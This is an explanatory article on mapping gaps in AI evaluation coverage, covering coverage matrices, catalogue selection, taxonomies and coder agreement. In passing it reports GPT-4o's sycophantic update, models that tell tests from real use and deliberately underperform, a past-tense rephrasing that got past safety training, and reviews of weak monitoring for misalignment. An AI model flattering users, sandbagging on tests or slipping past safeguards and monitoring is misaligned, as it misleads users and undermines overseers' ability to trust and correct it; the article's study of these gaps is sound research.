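# Mapping what AI evaluations leave unmeasured

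## What it means for something to go unmeasured

AI evaluation is the systematic assessment of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or how it affects the world. Companies use evaluations to compare products and decide whether a new system is fit for release. Governments ask for them as evidence of safety, and researchers use them to test whether a new method works. Thousands of evaluations now exist, but they cluster around certain subjects, and some abilities and risks have few tests or none. A small body of research covers these gaps. Its basic product is the *gap map*, a study that compares existing evaluations with a list of what evaluators ought to measure and reports what is thinly covered or missing.

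### Basic terms

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses *evaluation* to cover both open-ended probing of a system and directed tests, in which the evaluator picks a target, turns it into something observable and measures it. A group of doctors who spend a week with a chatbot and write down what troubles them are doing an evaluation. A *benchmark* is a standardised evaluation with fixed tasks and scoring that allows people to compare systems, such as a set of two thousand multiple-choice exam questions with an answer key.

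*Capability* is what a system can do, and *propensity* is what it tends to do. A system that can write a convincing fraudulent email has the capability, but whether it writes one at a stranger's request depends on its propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that more capability should only help on a task, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. They give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The even chance is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), so an over-cautious system and a reckless one both choose badly, even if both can calculate the averages. In their experiments, capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone. Weidinger and colleagues add that capability tests are necessary but insufficient for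 judging safety, which also depends on how people use a system and on its wider effects on society.

A *modality* is a form of input or output, such as text, image, sound or video. A test that asks the system to summarise a recorded phone call covers sound. An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal, for instance by opening a browser, comparing trains and buying a ticket. A *single-turn* test consists of one prompt and one answer, such as a request for a bomb recipe and the reply. A *multi-turn* test is an exchange of several messages. For example, a tester might keep objecting to a correct answer to see whether the system abandons it.

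### A coverage matrix in miniature

Most gap maps are based on a *coverage matrix*, a table with evaluations on one side, categories on the other, and a mark where an evaluation tests a category. The five benchmarks in the fictitious example below are Quiz (exam questions in twenty school subjects), Digest (questions about newspaper articles), Patch (bugs to fix in Python programs), Errand (200 website-building jobs for an agent, twenty of them for scammers) and Candour (trivia questions, which its makers present as a test of honesty).

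| | Factual knowledge | Programming | Refusing to help with crime | Honesty | Understanding speech | Help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | ● | | | | | |
| Digest | ● | | | | | |
| Patch | | ● | | | | |
| Errand | | ● | ● | | | |
| Candour | | | | ● | | |

Each row lists what one benchmark covers. Errand, for example, tests programming and, in a tenth of its jobs, refusal. Each column collects everything available on one category. Of the thirty cells, 24 are blank, but most of those blanks are harmless, since a set of Python faults isn't expected to test knowledge of history. Gaps in coverage have to be judged by column. There are four gaps, with different causes, although only two columns are empty.

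The simplest gap is speech, because nobody has built a test for it. Refusal has a mark, but it is based on only twenty jobs, all about a fraudulent website, which is too little evidence to predict how the system would answer someone who wanted to forge a prescription. Honesty also has a mark, but Candour, the test behind it, is another test of factual knowledge. A system can get full marks on trivia by knowing the answers and still lie when a lie would please the user. For biological weapons, suppose that the developer runs a test before every release and keeps the results private. Outsiders can't use those results, and anyone who draws the map from published work will be unable to tell this column from the speech column.

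A gap may mean that no test exists, or that a test exists but is thin, mislabelled or unpublished. A matrix of benchmarks against risks therefore needs to show degrees of coverage. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares 40 benchmarks with a list of risks and separates primary from partial coverage. Seven benchmarks partially cover robustness and reliability, but none has it as a primary subject, so it would appear unmeasured in a matrix that counted only primary coverage.

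### Tests as evidence

If no test for a risk exists, nobody can currently assess that risk by testing, but the existence of tests does not mean that anyone has assessed it well.

A missing test is not evidence of danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty about hidden capabilities but do not prove that they exist. The paper also distinguishes the behaviours that are relevant in a given setting from those that evaluation has adequately characterised. A weak test does not meet that standard, because it removes little of the uncertainty.

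On the second half, the broadest review is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from nominees of more than thirty countries and international organisations. They describe an "evaluation gap", by which they mean that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. (This differs from a gap in coverage. The tests are there, and they mislead.)

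Many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are meant to measure. Multiple-choice questions let a model reach the right answer by shortcuts. The questions may also have appeared in the model's training data, a problem called data contamination, which most developers neither track nor disclose. Even a sound score may not reflect how a model behaves in other settings. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot foresee every way a system will fail. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get around safety training.

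Failure on a test of a dangerous ability is especially hard to interpret. Completing the task shows that a system has the ability, but a system that fails might still succeed with different prompts, different tools or more effort. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some have performed below their ability in experiments. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that the tests available at the time could not rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

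The choice of categories can also mislead. Developers decide in advance which harms a safety benchmark will contain, and Gaikwad (2026) observes in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that attackers working within that set, whether human or automated, cannot find harms outside it. Recent studies report that automated attackers find more vulnerabilities than people do, and at lower cost, but this doesn't show whether the benchmark contains the right harms. Gaikwad found that non-English prompts to a current open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) elicited harms that English benchmarks had missed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that concentrating on familiar risks invites unwarranted confidence. Extensive results on those risks can therefore do more damage than having no results.

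### Who relies on the tests

A gap in measurement matters most to a developer when it has to decide whether to release a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The standard evaluations had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they had no figures to support this, because no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of sound advice. OpenAI relied on the good results and completed the release on Friday 25 April. It could see the problem by Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday.

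Sycophancy was already a known category. OpenAI discouraged it in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and its researchers were studying related behaviour. In the matrix, sycophancy had a column, but the column had no mark in it. OpenAI has since said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over qualitative warnings even when the measurements look favourable.

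A regulator who asks for evidence will mostly receive evidence about whatever people already know how to test. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about a hundred studies of benchmarks' shortcomings. It describes their growing role in regulation and their excessive focus on text and one-time testing, even as systems increasingly combine modalities and interact with people and other software. Demand for evidence is still rising, and LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. If regulators only required published benchmark scores, the developer in the miniature example would submit plenty of evidence about factual knowledge and none about speech.

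Such a regulator needs to know which kind of gap it faces, since the remedies differ. A disclosure rule would reveal the biological weapons results but would not help with speech, where somebody must first build a test. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know how their models performed on internal evaluations and that much of this information never reaches outsiders. There is also no widely accepted taxonomy of capabilities (a list of categories for sorting evaluations), so officials have to assemble a picture from scattered benchmarks.

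Researchers who build AI systems change what those systems can do. They try to raise scores, and they tend to give less attention to whatever has no score. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) gives two well-known cases. MMLU, a large set of exam questions, favours recall of facts over knowing when to decline to answer. SWE-Bench, a test of software engineering, covers only repairs to Python programs that must pass automated checks. Models tuned for these benchmarks then look strongest in the areas that the benchmarks over-represent.

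Language may be the most consequential example. Benchmarks lean heavily towards English, and Bengio and colleagues argue that this leaves languages with less digital text understudied and underoptimised. They cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. It is hard to say how much of that difference the benchmarks caused, because training data also lean towards English.

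### Why a map needs a purpose

Raji and colleagues explain in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) why a benchmark big enough to cover everything would not solve the problem. The title alludes to a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. He walks through rooms with arbitrary themes, including one devoted to carrots, until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

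Raji and colleagues define a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that stand for some task or ability, and that a community of researchers has adopted as a common way to compare methods. Scores on a benchmark measure that ability only if the dataset represents it, a property that psychologists call construct validity. For a narrow task, the builders of a benchmark can describe the situations that matter and sample from them. No such list of situations exists for general ability, so they use whatever data is available. Raji and colleagues examine ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that became the standard benchmark for machine vision, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks that became the standard for language understanding. Both were convenience samples, but researchers treated high scores on them as progress towards general ability and directed their own work accordingly. Adding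 more data would not solve this problem, because any finite collection still covers only particular cases. Raji and colleagues call instead for tasks with a well-defined scope, and for claims that stay within it.

A serious reply to this objection is that psychologists infer general traits from finite tests, and some AI researchers now do the same. In the standard model that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues set out, the probability that a system succeeds at a task is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. If researchers rate new tasks on the same difficulty scale, they can predict results on tasks that were never in the benchmark. Where these predictions hold up, a finite test does support conclusions beyond its own questions, which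 makes the objection much weaker for that ability. The objection still applies to the list of abilities, because someone has to choose which ones to include.

That choice depends on what the map is for. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) points out that a measurement of how well a system classifies cases has a different significance in criminal justice than in recommending entertainment. The significance of a blank in a matrix also depends on how the system will be used. A firm that wants an assistant for its programmers can ignore the empty speech column in the miniature example, but a health service that plans to put the system on a telephone line needs those results. It would also want columns that the table lacks, such as one for recognising a caller in distress.

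## Choosing which evaluations to count

The first step in drawing a gap map is to build a *catalogue*, the set of evaluations the map will count. Nobody has a complete list of AI evaluations, so the mapmaker must start from an existing source, such as the papers at a conference or the tests in companies' release reports. Statisticians call such a source a *sampling frame*. An evaluation outside the frame cannot appear on the map, so a category whose tests all lie outside it will look empty.

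### Where catalogues come from

| Sampling frame | What it holds | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conference proceedings | Peer-reviewed papers that introduce benchmarks | Tests that companies release without peer review, work in specialist journals, very recent work |
| Literature searches | Papers from many venues that match certain search terms | Papers that use other words for the same thing, tests that have no paper |
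| Developers' release reports | Tests that a company ran on its model and chose to report | Results that the company keeps private, tests that only outsiders run |
| Leaderboards | Benchmarks on which a website ranks current models | Open-ended probing, tests without a simple score, tests that few people follow |
| Online registries | Whatever contributors have entered | Whatever nobody has entered, and often any description of the test |

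These sources overlap little. *Harder Than the Task* (2026), which examines how far benchmarks reflect conditions inside organisations, draws on three of them. It takes 106 benchmarks from two public indices, 321 from papers that six leading conferences selected for a talk, spotlight or award, and 166 that at least two of five AI companies reported for their flagship models. These 593 entries cover 522 different benchmarks. Since only 71 entries are repeats, at least 451 of the benchmarks (86%) come from a single source.

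The selection rules explain part of this. Ordinary conference papers don't qualify, and the two-company rule removes tests that only one developer uses in-house. But at least 95 of the 166 benchmarks from company reports are not in the conference group, and a map based on either group alone would leave out much of the other.

Another weakness of registries is that an entry may contain little more than a name. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for making evaluation reports easier to interpret, sorts 635 benchmarks into categories. A language model sorted them from their names alone, after people had checked a first batch of 50. One rule treats "agent" or "world" in a name as a sign that the benchmark tests agents, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Sorting by name is an easy way to get an overview, but it would probably put Candour, the trivia quiz in the miniature matrix, under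 honesty.

### From 46,114 papers to 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines whether benchmarks for large language models measure what they are supposed to measure. The paper describes each step of its selection, so readers can see where it could have missed benchmarks. The starting pool was every paper from the machine-learning conferences ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS between 2018 and 2024, and from the language-processing conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP between 2020 and 2024.

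| Step | Papers removed | Papers left |
|---|---|---|
| All papers from the six conferences | | 46,114 |
| Search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" | 43,925 | 2,189 |
| Language model: does the paper create a new benchmark? | 1,251 | 938 |
| Language model: does it stay within text and images? | 92 | 846 |
| Language model: is the benchmark the paper's main subject? | 324 | 522 |
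| Expert reading | 77 | 445 |

The keyword search brought in many papers that merely reported better scores on existing benchmarks. To remove them, Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, read each title and abstract and answer the three questions in the table. That left 522 papers, which is coincidentally also the total in *Harder Than the Task*. Twenty-nine expert reviewers divided these by field and made the final selection, applying the same criteria again and also dropping papers that only repackaged older benchmarks.

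Bean and colleagues tested the automatic screen by sorting 50 of the 2,189 papers by hand. The model had correctly kept eight papers and correctly rejected 39. It had wrongly kept two and wrongly rejected one. *Precision* is the share of the kept papers that belonged, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. *Recall* is the share of the papers that belonged which the model kept, here 8 out of 9, or 89%. The *F1 score* combines the two in a way that punishes a low value of either:

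F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 84%

F1 gives equal weight to wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions, but wrong exclusions do more harm to a gap map. The experts read every paper that the model kept, so a wrong inclusion only took up some of their time. Nobody systematically reread the papers that the model rejected. A screen with 89% precision and 80% recall would have the same F1 score but would lose almost twice as many relevant papers.

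The recall figure is also very uncertain, because it rests on nine papers. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 98%. If recall was 89%, the screen lost about 56 benchmarks and kept 445. The loss would be about 340 if recall was 57%, and about 10 if it was 98%.

A search of the catalogue may find no tests of a particular ability because the screen missed them. If the screen misses one relevant paper in nine at random, the chance that it missed every paper on that ability is 1 in 9 if the pool contained one, and 1 in 729 if it contained three. Random errors will therefore sometimes hide the only benchmark for an ability, but will rarely hide all of them when there are several.

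Errors that affect a whole category are more dangerous. The keyword search could miss almost all the papers from a research community that calls its tests "datasets" or "challenge sets". The check on 50 papers would not reveal this, since all 50 had already passed that search. The question about text and images removed 92 papers on purpose, so the lack of speech benchmarks in the final collection is not evidence that none exist. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the screen may have introduced systematic errors, and that their choice of conferences misses benchmarks from specialist venues and from companies that skip peer review. Only 33 of the papers came purely from industry, compared with 230 from academia and 186 from both.

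People can easily omit such limits when they retell the result. In a short web summary of the review, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) refer to "all 445 recent AI benchmarks in leading AI conferences". A reader who knew only that phrase could reasonably conclude that a subject missing from the 445 was also missing from the conferences.

### What the review found

Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5% of the benchmarks. Alignment (whether a model behaves as people want) accounted for 8.1% and code generation for 5.7%. The reviewers classed 321 benchmarks as tests of a general capability and 118 as tests of a specific application.

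About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. "Harmlessness" is typical, since people disagree about what it includes. Of the benchmarks, 61% measured a combination of separate abilities. An agent's competence, for example, might include recognising what a user intends and producing output in the right format. A mark for such a benchmark in a coverage matrix may hide very uneven coverage of those abilities.

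Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in plain English. More than a quarter (28.5%) used only artificial tasks, such as reading invented conversations and answering questions about what the speakers believe. Just over half of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

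Some of these figures are firmer than others. Two reviewers independently coded each paper in a random sample of 46, and they agreed on whether a paper belonged in the review 93% of the time. On whether a paper defined its subject, a yes-or-no question, they agreed 54% of the time, when coin tosses would have given 50%. Bean and colleagues correct for chance with the formula

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

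where P is the observed rate of agreement and k is the number of possible answers. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce. Inclusion scored 0.87 and the presence of a definition 0.07, while the realism of the tasks scored 0.15. The catalogue is therefore much more dependable as a list of benchmarks than as a measure of how many define their subject or use realistic tasks.

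### What counts as one evaluation

Bean and colleagues counted papers, which in their case is nearly the same as counting benchmarks. A mapmaker could also count the questions inside the benchmarks, the published results, or the times someone uses a result to make a decision. The table below gives all four counts for the benchmarks in the miniature matrix, using invented numbers. Errand, the set of 200 website-building jobs, appears under both programming and refusal in the first column, and the second column divides its jobs between them.

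| | Benchmarks | Questions or jobs | Published results | Developers who consult the results before a release (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 2 | 7,000 | 45 | 4 |
| Programming | 2 | 480 | 53 | 9 |
| Refusing to help with crime | 1 | 20 | 0 | 7 |
| Honesty | 1 | 500 | 2 | 0 |

Factual knowledge and programming are equally well covered by number of benchmarks, as are refusal and honesty. Factual knowledge has seven-eighths of the 8,000 questions, while refusal has 20. Programming leads in published results and refusal does not appear, because developers publish a single score for Errand, which mostly reflects website building. But seven in ten developers look at the 20 refusal jobs separately before they release a model, so refusal ranks second by use.

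Counting benchmarks is useful for finding out whether a test exists. Counting questions helps show how precise a score is, although a thousand more questions of the same kind add little other information. Counting published results shows what outsiders can find out about particular models, and *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a community repository that collects these results in a common format. However, a count of results can include hundreds of entries for a popular benchmark and none for an unused one.

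Use is the hardest to count, because most decisions leave no public trace. Activity in a benchmark's code repository is a rough substitute. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) records this activity for 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026, only seven of which reach its "Popular" tier. Solanke argues that the field's main problem is fragmentation, not scarcity. Two benchmarks may both report a "safety score" but differ in who judges the answers, how they combine the judgements and what kind of attacker they assume. Adding up such benchmarks overstates how solid the coverage is.

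Results over time can also show when a benchmark has stopped being informative. The earlier large catalogues focused on this, studying the field's progress more than its gaps. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott and colleagues set out to extend earlier work, including a study of 25 popular benchmarks, to a vast number of AI tasks. They based their map on a knowledge graph of AI tasks, a database that stores items and the links between them. They analysed computer vision and language processing in particular, tracking the best result on each benchmark from year to year. Scores kept rising on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, but levelled off on UCF101, a video benchmark. On PROTEINS, they stagnated and then jumped.

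A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies saturation systematically. A catalogue that counts benchmarks without considering their results treats saturated and unsaturated tests alike, so a category can appear well covered even when none of its tests still distinguishes one current system from another.

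### Evaluations that stay private

All of these sampling frames are public, so they miss results that developers keep private. Governments also withhold results, especially on weapons, where the questions themselves might help an attacker. A public catalogue can therefore show only that a subject has not been measured publicly.

Outside evaluators can sometimes see more. Major AI companies have committed to giving evaluators access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful. Recent work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows why that question arises.

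In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report*, which assesses the dangers posed by its Claude models, and gave METR a fuller version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the argument that the models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples missing from the public version led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

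That last finding shows that private evidence can cast doubt on entries in a catalogue as well as fill gaps. The public report has a section on evaluations of the monitoring, so someone compiling a catalogue could fairly have marked the subject as covered, but the private evidence gave a reason to trust that mark less.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal report, so they could assess only the evidence that Anthropic had chosen to include. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the text. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the draft.

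METR had much wider access for its next project, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that this time the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evaluators therefore learned more than they had in the earlier review, but their readers had to take more on trust. Even with wider access, the evaluators could not settle every question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

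METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but differs in considering it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders cannot fully check which reading of the evidence is better.

Wide access does not always lead to heavy redaction. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

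For some risks, even complete access might reveal no adequate test. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. If Cotra is right, a map based on every company's files could list many evaluations for this risk that provide little evidence about it.

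A catalogue can at least separate private evaluations from missing ones. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns an earlier Anthropic report, lists its public and non-public evidence separately. The non-public list includes an internal review of the report and some results of internal monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating research. A gap map could do the same by adding a third kind of mark for evaluations that are known to exist but whose results are not public. In the miniature matrix, that mark would distinguish the biological weapons column from the speech column, if the developer had disclosed that it ran the test.

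## Listing what ought to be measured and sorting evaluations against it

Once the catalogue is complete, the mapmaker needs a *taxonomy*, a list of the capabilities, risks or effects that form the columns of the coverage matrix. The mapmaker then assigns each evaluation to those categories under written rules, a step called *coding*. Both steps require judgement, and a poor choice at either can hide a real gap or create a false one.

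### Where the categories come from

| Source of the categories | Typical categories | Suits | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Fraud, discrimination, help with biological weapons | Deciding whether a system is safe to release | Harms that nobody has foreseen |
| Law | Accuracy, robustness, security | Showing a regulator where evidence is lacking | Effects that the law does not mention |
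| Human abilities | Logical reasoning, understanding other minds | Explaining and predicting performance | Strengths and failures that people don't share |
| The catalogue itself | Subjects that existing evaluations have in common | Describing what researchers work on | Anything that nobody has tested |

A list of harms misses any that its writers didn't foresee. A list based on law has clear authority, but it changes only as fast as the law does. For example, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and a gap map called Bench-2-CoP takes its columns from the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

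Psychologists have compiled lists of human abilities for more than a century, and AI researchers can adapt them. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues did this for language models in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026). They started from a list of 14 abilities that draws on human psychology and research on animals and AI, and ended up with 18 scales. Eleven are for general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two are for how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can also make it hard. An ability had to be general enough to matter in many human activities and simple enough to explain in plain language. Two abilities counted as distinct if many tasks could conceivably need a lot of one and little of the other, even if people or current models tend to have both or neither.

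This list is incomplete too. Zhou and colleagues limited it to text and so dropped auditory processing, which means a map with these columns could not show the missing speech tests in the miniature matrix. They add in the paper's supplement that every taxonomy reflects a culture, partly because its categories have to make sense to the people who use them.

The easiest way to make the list is to group the evaluations in the catalogue by subject and name each group. For the five benchmarks in the miniature matrix, the groups would be factual knowledge, programming, refusal and honesty. Speech and biological weapons would have no column, because none of the five benchmarks covers them. However large the catalogue, a list made this way leaves out every untested subject, so the matrix has no empty columns. The list can still reveal thin coverage, like the twenty refusal jobs.

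Some researchers use statistics to derive abilities from test scores, looking for groups of benchmarks on which the same models do well. This method cannot find an ability that no benchmark tests, because there are no scores for it. Zhou and colleagues describe one such study that found three underlying abilities and another that found a single general one.

The results also depend on which models are available. Zhou and colleagues point out that their reasoning scales might have separated few of the models common until 2024. The scales became much more informative in 2025, when models that reason step by step before answering became widespread. A taxonomy fitted to the earlier models could have left reasoning out and missed the change.

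### HELM and its list of omissions

Benchmark builders who list categories before choosing tests can also state what they left out. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, an early benchmark of this kind. Earlier suites were collections of datasets, whereas HELM started from the possible uses of a language model, called scenarios. Each scenario combines a task, a type of material and a language, such as summarising news articles in English. Liang and colleagues also listed the qualities people might want from a model, then chose a subset of each list based on coverage, value to users and feasibility.

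The core of HELM has 16 scenarios and seven groups of measures: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. That makes 112 pairs of scenario and measure group, of which Liang and colleagues measured 98, or 87.5%. Before HELM, the average model had published results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. Liang and colleagues raised the average to 96% by running 30 models under the same conditions.

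These percentages are shares of the 16 scenarios that Liang and colleagues selected, and the full range of uses is far larger. The declared omissions, which include languages other than English, question answering in neglected English dialects, and measures of trustworthiness, are therefore as informative as the scores. They show readers which cells were left blank deliberately.

An evaluation can cover only a small part of the item it is listed under. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) praises HELM for describing its omissions thoroughly, but observes that its only dataset for sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) consisted of English film reviews. A model could do well on film reviews and still misread a complaint to a bank.

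### Sorting by more than subject

Evaluations can be sorted by more than their subject. *Faceted coding* classifies each evaluation on several separate questions, called facets, much as an online shop lets customers filter shoes by size, colour and price. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo proposed 18 facets for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. They took the three groups below from standards for educational and psychological testing.

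| Facet | What the coder chooses between |
|---|---|
| **Validity: what the evaluation measures** | |
| Capability | Performance on one task, or a broader capability |
| Coverage | A biased or a representative sample of the subject |
| Purpose | Research, checking conformity with a standard, or something else |
| Realism | Toy problem, game, realistic setting or real life |
| Reference | An absolute score, or a score relative to something such as human performance |
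| Specificity | Only the intended skill, or other skills mixed in |
| **Consistency: how it measures** | |
| Adjustability | Unsorted items, items labelled by features such as difficulty, or items chosen in response to earlier results |
| Containedness | Full, partial or no isolation from outside influences |
| Judgeability | Automated, manual or mixed scoring |
| Reliability | Whether the same system would get a similar result again |
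| Reproducibility | Exactly repeatable, subject to chance, or not repeatable |
| Variation | Fixed items, altered items or newly generated items |
| **Fairness: which systems it measures** | |
| Ambition | Short-term or long-term goals |
| Antecedents | Made for AI, or adapted from a test for people |
| Autonomy | A system on its own, a system working with others (such as people), or a component |
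| Objectivity | A loose, customised or fully independent specification |
| Partiality | Whether it unduly favours some technologies, conditions or cultures |
| Progression | A score at one moment, or development during the test |

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, is a good test of the scheme. Some of its codes follow directly from its design. The photographs are fixed (Variation), a program compares each answer with the label (Judgeability), and researchers built it for AI (Antecedents). Capability is harder to code because recognising objects could count as either a specific task or a general visual ability.

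Rating ImageNet on Coverage and Partiality requires knowing how it has worked in practice. Coverage concerns the subject matter, and Partiality concerns the systems being tested. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo had a team of students apply the facets to 36 well-known evaluations. The students consistently rated ImageNet as biased in Coverage, and it was the only evaluation that more than half of the students considered partial. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo suggest that some forms of partiality become apparent only after people have used an evaluation many times. If so, new benchmarks will tend to look fairer than old ones.

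Facets can reveal gaps that no list of subjects would show. Only one of the 36 evaluations tested an AI system working with people, and a conventional matrix could have a mark in every column yet contain no evidence about such collaboration. Nearly all of the evaluations used fixed data, and few adapted their questions to the system's earlier answers. About 27% had biased coverage, and about a third had scores that partly reflected skills other than the intended one. The selection favoured popular and current evaluations, so these proportions may not hold for the thousands of others.

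### Writing the rules down

A *codebook* contains the rules for coding. It should define each category, specify what evidence counts and where coders should look for it, and explain how to code borderline cases. For the miniature matrix, a rule for refusal might be "Mark this category if at least one item requests help with a crime and the scoring rewards the system for declining." Errand would qualify, and a second rule could class its coverage as partial if fewer than a hundred items meet the condition. A rule for honesty might require that the system can know the truth and has some reason to state something else. Candour, the trivia quiz, would not meet that requirement, even if its makers call it a test of honesty.

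Small instructions to coders matter as much as definitions. In their review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues asked whether each dataset came with extra information about its items, such as topic or difficulty. They told coders to count only information given in the paper and not to open the dataset. All the coders therefore looked at the same evidence, but they missed any labels that were left out of the paper.

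The best way to find unclear rules is to have several people code the same few evaluations. In the OECD project, the two coordinators and four students all coded the first two evaluations. All four students then coded eleven more and discussed the results to refine the rules. Once their ratings were consistent enough, two students coded each of the remaining 23, which saved labour while still providing a second opinion on every evaluation.

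Coders should work separately at first, and the mapmaker should calculate their agreement before they discuss their codes. Discussion improves the final codes, but it also removes the disagreements that show which rules are unclear.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose that two coders read 100 benchmarks and decide whether each one tests honesty.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
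| **Coder A: yes** | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| **Coder A: no** | 3 | 90 | 93 |
| **Total** | 7 | 93 | 100 |

They agree on 94 of the 100, which sounds excellent. But both coders say no most of the time, so they would agree on most benchmarks even if they had handed out their answers at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Here P is the observed rate of agreement and C is the rate expected by chance, given how often each coder says yes. Each says yes to 7% of the benchmarks. By chance, both would say yes to 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5% of them and no to 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5%, so C is about 87%. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.54, which means the coders' agreement is just over halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

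The result is mediocre because both coders marked yes for only four of the ten benchmarks that received a yes from at least one of them. The honesty column therefore contains four benchmarks if a mark requires both coders to agree, and ten if one coder's yes is enough.

Bean and colleagues avoided Cohen's kappa because it can be low when nearly all the labels are the same, even if the coders rarely disagree. Their formula, given earlier, is the Brennan–Prediger version of kappa. It averaged 0.52 over their 30 questions, and it gives 0.88 for the example above.

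That is too generous for a gap map, where the rare answer is the important one. If each coder had instead said that three benchmarks test honesty, with none in common, they would still agree on 94 out of 100, and the Brennan–Prediger figure would still be 0.88. Cohen's kappa would be about −0.03, slightly worse than chance. For a rare category, the safest course is to publish all four counts and have someone re-examine every benchmark that either coder marked yes.

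The usual practice of double-coding a random sample also works poorly for rare categories. Bean and colleagues double-coded 46 of their 445 papers. If only four of the 445 tested a particular ability, there is about a 65% chance that the sample would include none of them. In that case, the agreement figure would not measure how well coders recognise such tests. A mapmaker can avoid this by deliberately adding likely examples to the sample.

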